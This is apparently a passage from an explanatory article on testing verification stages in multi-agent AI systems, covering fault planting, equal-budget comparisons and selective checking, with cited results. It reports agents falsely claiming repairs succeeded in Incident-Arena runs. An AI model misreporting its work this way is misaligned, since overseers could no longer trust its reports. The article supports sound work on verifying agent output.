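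The measurement should also count only the faults that the workers would have missed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents checked their own work in almost every run and detected 61% of their wrong results on average. A separate stage mostly receives the wrong results that the workers did not detect, so testing it on easy faults will overstate its contribution.

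### Planting faults

Waiting for natural failures is slow, and somebody has to find out afterwards which results were faulty. A tester can plant faults instead:

1. Collect requests, and have someone who doesn't work on the system write tests from the users' words. Neither the agents nor the checking stage may see these hidden tests, and the developers mustn't tune the system on them.
2. Run the system and keep the merged results that pass. These are the clean controls. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of fault-planting tests, plants a fault only where the agent has first solved the clean task, since a failure might otherwise have nothing to do with the fault.
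3. Copy each control and plant one fault in the copy. For merged work, the most useful faults are a dropped requirement and a broken interface. On a repaired sign-up page, the tester could remove the download button in one copy, and in another attach the email code to the button press again.
4. Run the hidden tests on each copy to confirm that the fault took effect.
5. Give the stage the faulty copies and the controls in random order, without labels, several times each. The faulty copies give *c* and the controls give *f*.
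6. Run the whole system on new requests with and without the stage, on the same budget, and score every result with the hidden tests. Repeat the runs, because the same system can succeed one time and fail the next.

Testers especially need to plant faults at the boundaries between agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for a tester to wait for them to occur.

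It is worth planting faults both in the merged product and earlier in the process. A fault in the merged product tests only the checking stage. An earlier fault, such as deleting requirement R5 from the orchestrator's plan, tests whether any part of the system recovers the requirement.

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues built 637 such pairs from the work of a personal-assistant agent, covering 13 kinds of fault. They compared their verifier, Sauron, with four others, two of which they also ran with the full log of the agent's actions. All the verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol.

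| Verifier | Faulty results flagged | Clean results flagged | Cost per result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, with the log | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | $0.07 |
| Gandalf, with the log | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | $0.24 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |

Without the log, Autorubric flagged clean results more often than faulty ones. In the 100-result example, accepting only the results it passed would lower the share of sound results from 60% to about 49%. Archipelago was barely better than chance here, although it had scored 0.92 on ordinary episodes, against Sauron's 0.96. That score combines missed faults and false objections. Testing with planted faults and clean controls revealed a weakness that the ordinary benchmark did not show.

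Performance also varies by kind of fault, which the averages don't show. Gandalf with the log did well overall, but when the agent's claims contradicted the final state, it flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones. A tester should therefore report dropped requirements and broken interfaces separately. Sanayei and colleagues built both the winning verifier and the test, so a developer should expect lower scores elsewhere.

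In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two judges running on small GPT-5 models reviewed evidence files about changes to computer networks. Both accepted all 24 files with a planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot. A simple program written to detect the four kinds of planted defect rejected all 24. The judges and the program all accepted the six clean files, but six is too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A checker that wrongly rejects 39% of clean files would accept all six 5% of the time.

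Small samples also make catch rates uncertain. If a stage catches 28 of 40 planted faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The apparent gain from ChatDev's review loop came from five of 32 programs.

A planted fault can also test whether the checking stage accepts a report without verifying it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) used a database fault that an outside process restored about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported the fault as fixed, but all 11 runs failed the outcome checks. In each of them, the agent had tested its repair successfully just before the fault came back. A checking stage would catch this if it repeated the test after a short wait, but not if it relied on the worker's saved output.

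### Giving the comparison the same budget

A high catch rate doesn't settle whether a checking stage is worth having, because the extra model calls might have helped if used another way. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* includes this tradeoff in its model of verified handoffs, where the verifier and the retry use tokens that the worker could have used on the task.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine studies that compared teams of agents with a single agent. The team beat one answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several independent answers combined, for example by majority vote. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote on the five agents' first answers 74.7%, so the debate lowered accuracy compared with voting at the start. Six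 of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the count doesn't show how often teams help in general.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes an asymmetric rule for reading such results. A tester can claim a gain only over a comparison system that used at least as many resources, and can rule one out only if a comparison system did at least as well with no more resources. Any other result is undecided. The resources are thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and tool use, and the tester must choose which to match before seeing any outcomes.

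In theory, extra agents that only read and write text should add little. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that a message can contain no more information about the right answer than the context its sender wrote it from. One agent that holds the whole context and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as a team. But real agents lose track of long contexts, and a check that runs the product adds information that was in no agent's context, such as the script's count of 41 confirmations.

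Better-organised checking can also help without extra tokens. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested checks on artificially generated web tasks. It found that 87.4% of the tasks were feasible after a coordinated set of checks, compared with 70.4% after checking by a single model verifier that used nearly the same number of tokens.

### Six workflows against one agent

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent. All of them ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, with the same tools and scoring. Each system made three attempts at each of 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reading, general reasoning, coding and following instructions.

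| Workflow | How it works | Correct answers | Tokens, relative to one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | Works alone, with tools | 76.65% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | Tries variants of its own prompt on each problem and combines the answers | 79.70% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | Three experts discuss the problem for two rounds, and a fourth agent extracts the answer | 74.94% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | Two agents debate for three rounds, and a third combines their views | 74.69% | 1.39 |
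| Jarvis | A controller gives parts of the problem to other agents and combines their results | 69.32% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | One agent instructs another and judges its answers for up to three rounds | 68.59% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | A critic reviews the first agent's answers for up to five rounds | 67.89% | 0.49 |

Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, only two of the six comparisons are decisive. ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and got fewer answers right, so neither showed a gain. EvoAgent did better than the single agent but used 27% more tokens, and the other three did worse but used less than half as many tokens as the single agent. Results also varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. ChatEval followed instructions correctly 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the single agent, but solved only 4% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition,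 compared with 49%.

AutoGen's critic is the closest of these to a checking stage, and its workflow came last. The critic had no tools and didn't directly receive the full record of the first agent's work. But Fu and colleagues didn't run the workflow without the critic, so it's unclear from the score whether the critic helped or hurt.

One ChatEval run on school mathematics allowed a more direct measurement of the effect of a second look, by comparing the first expert's answer with the final one on 371 problems. The discussion corrected 6 of 21 wrong answers (29%) but turned 36 of 350 right answers (10%) into wrong ones. Because far more answers were right to begin with, the number of right answers fell from 350 to 320. On a question about fruit, the last expert still had the correct answer, 12, but the system submitted 10. A check on the discussion would have missed that error because it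 arose on the way to the final output.

Fu and colleagues also tried a team in Claude Code, again running on GPT-4.1, with a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer. It solved 110 of 165 general-assistant tasks (67%), while the best of the other workflows solved 77. The team ran in different software under different limits, so the gap can't be attributed to the verifier. In a task about the number of non-native crocodiles found in Florida, the verifier received the answer, 11, with a task identifier and one sentence of reasoning. It confirmed that 11 was a whole number in the right format and consistent with the reasoning, then passed it on. The answer was correct, but the verifier hadn't checked the database it came from. In detailed records from four batches of tasks, the verifier never sent work back. Fu and colleagues leave testing the team without its verifier to future work.

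### Choosing which results to check

A checking stage can check only some of the work. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested selective checks on the 500 bug fixes of SWE-bench Verified, using the MiniMax-M2.7 model. At each checked step, the agent proposes several actions and a verifier picks one.

| What the verifier does | Bugs fixed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 |
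| Checks every step | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Checks every fifth step | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Checks only the closing steps, 4% of the total | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| A small trained model decides which steps to check, about 3% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Picks one of three complete attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |

Checking only the closing steps cost far less than checking everything and did no worse. The differences in bugs fixed are too small to rank the arrangements with confidence, because the unchecked agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The cost for the trained model also excludes the computing needed to run it.

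*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) works out when disagreement among agents answering the same question is a good sign of where to check. It uses calculated votes rather than actual language models. Nine workers vote yes or no, and each is wrong 20% of the time, except in the 10% of cases where they share a bad source and each is wrong 80% of the time. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict in about a quarter of the cases.

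Without checks, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. Checking random cases lowers this to 9.06%, and checking the close votes (5–4 and 6–3) lowers it to 7.93%. But if the bad source misleads each worker 90% of the time, random checks do better than checking close votes, with an error rate of 9.41% compared to 9.98%. Checking the unanimous votes first gives an error rate of 6.73%.

The reversal follows from the probabilities of a unanimous vote. All nine workers are right in an ordinary case with probability 0.8⁹, or 13.4%, and all nine are wrong in a bad-source case with probability 0.9⁹, or 38.7%. Ordinary cases are nine times as common, so about 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. With the milder bad source, 10% are wrong.

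The verifier also has to be unaffected by the bad source. If it is always wrong when the workers share a bad source, then with the milder source, checking every case leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than checking none.

The warning about agreement applies to merged work too, though these numbers don't carry over directly because workers produce different parts and seldom vote on the same question. Three success reports for the sign-up page amount to a unanimous vote, so an orchestrator that checked only when its workers disagreed would not have checked the page. Krishnamaneni and Kurni advise estimating both the majority's and the verifier's error rates from labelled cases at every level of agreement, then testing the resulting rule on held-out cases.

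### Another attempt, or a stronger agent

The money for a check could instead buy a second attempt, but then a person or model has to choose between the attempts. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, at least one of three attempts fixed the bug in 82.2% of tasks. A model choosing among the three picked a successful one in only 75.9% of tasks, barely above the success rate of a single attempt.

In the 100-result example, suppose the orchestrator redoes every rejected job once and accepts the second version unchecked. If second attempts succeed as often as first ones, the stage with the 70% catch rate leads to 34 new attempts and about 74 sound results. The weaker stage leads to 16 new attempts and about 64 sound results. Both totals of sound results are optimistic, because the rejected jobs include the hardest ones.

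A stronger single agent on the same budget therefore has to beat 74, not 60. Its budget should include the tokens used for delegation, since parallel workers had already multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3 in Li and colleagues' runs. It should also be told to test its own work against the request. Otherwise the checking stage gets credit for checks that one sentence in a prompt could have produced.

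Money spent on checking could go to better instructions instead. In Zhang, Xu and Chen's retail tasks, a prewritten plan for each task raised the success rate by 7 points compared with a jumble of words of the same length. They valued each addition under assumed prices for success and error. When accepting a faulty result cost $2, the plan was worth more than the check, at $1.97 per run versus $0.96. When it cost $200, the check was worth more, at $97 versus $35.

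### When a person should check last

A person should make the final check when a faulty result would be expensive or impossible to undo, or when only the user can judge the result, as with matters of taste and inferred requirements. The check has to come before any irreversible step.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much to spend on human review. After the stage with the 70% catch rate, 18% of accepted results are still faulty. If a reviewer finds 80% of those and each missed fault would cost $200, reviewing one result saves about $29 on average, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If each missed fault would cost only $2, review saves about 29 cents, which is less than the reviewer's time costs.

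People can't review every result, but they can review a random sample of accepted ones to see what the stage misses. If a reviewer examines 50 and finds 9 faulty, the true share of faulty results probably lies between 10% and 31%, which is precise enough to tell a useful stage from a useless one. The sample should include results that every agent approved. The reviewer also needs the original request and a working copy of the product, because reading only the passing marks from earlier checks adds little. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, as the disagreements among METR's maintainers showed.

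The organiser should try the sign-up page before sharing the link. That takes a few minutes, and nobody can recall a confirmation email once it has gone out.
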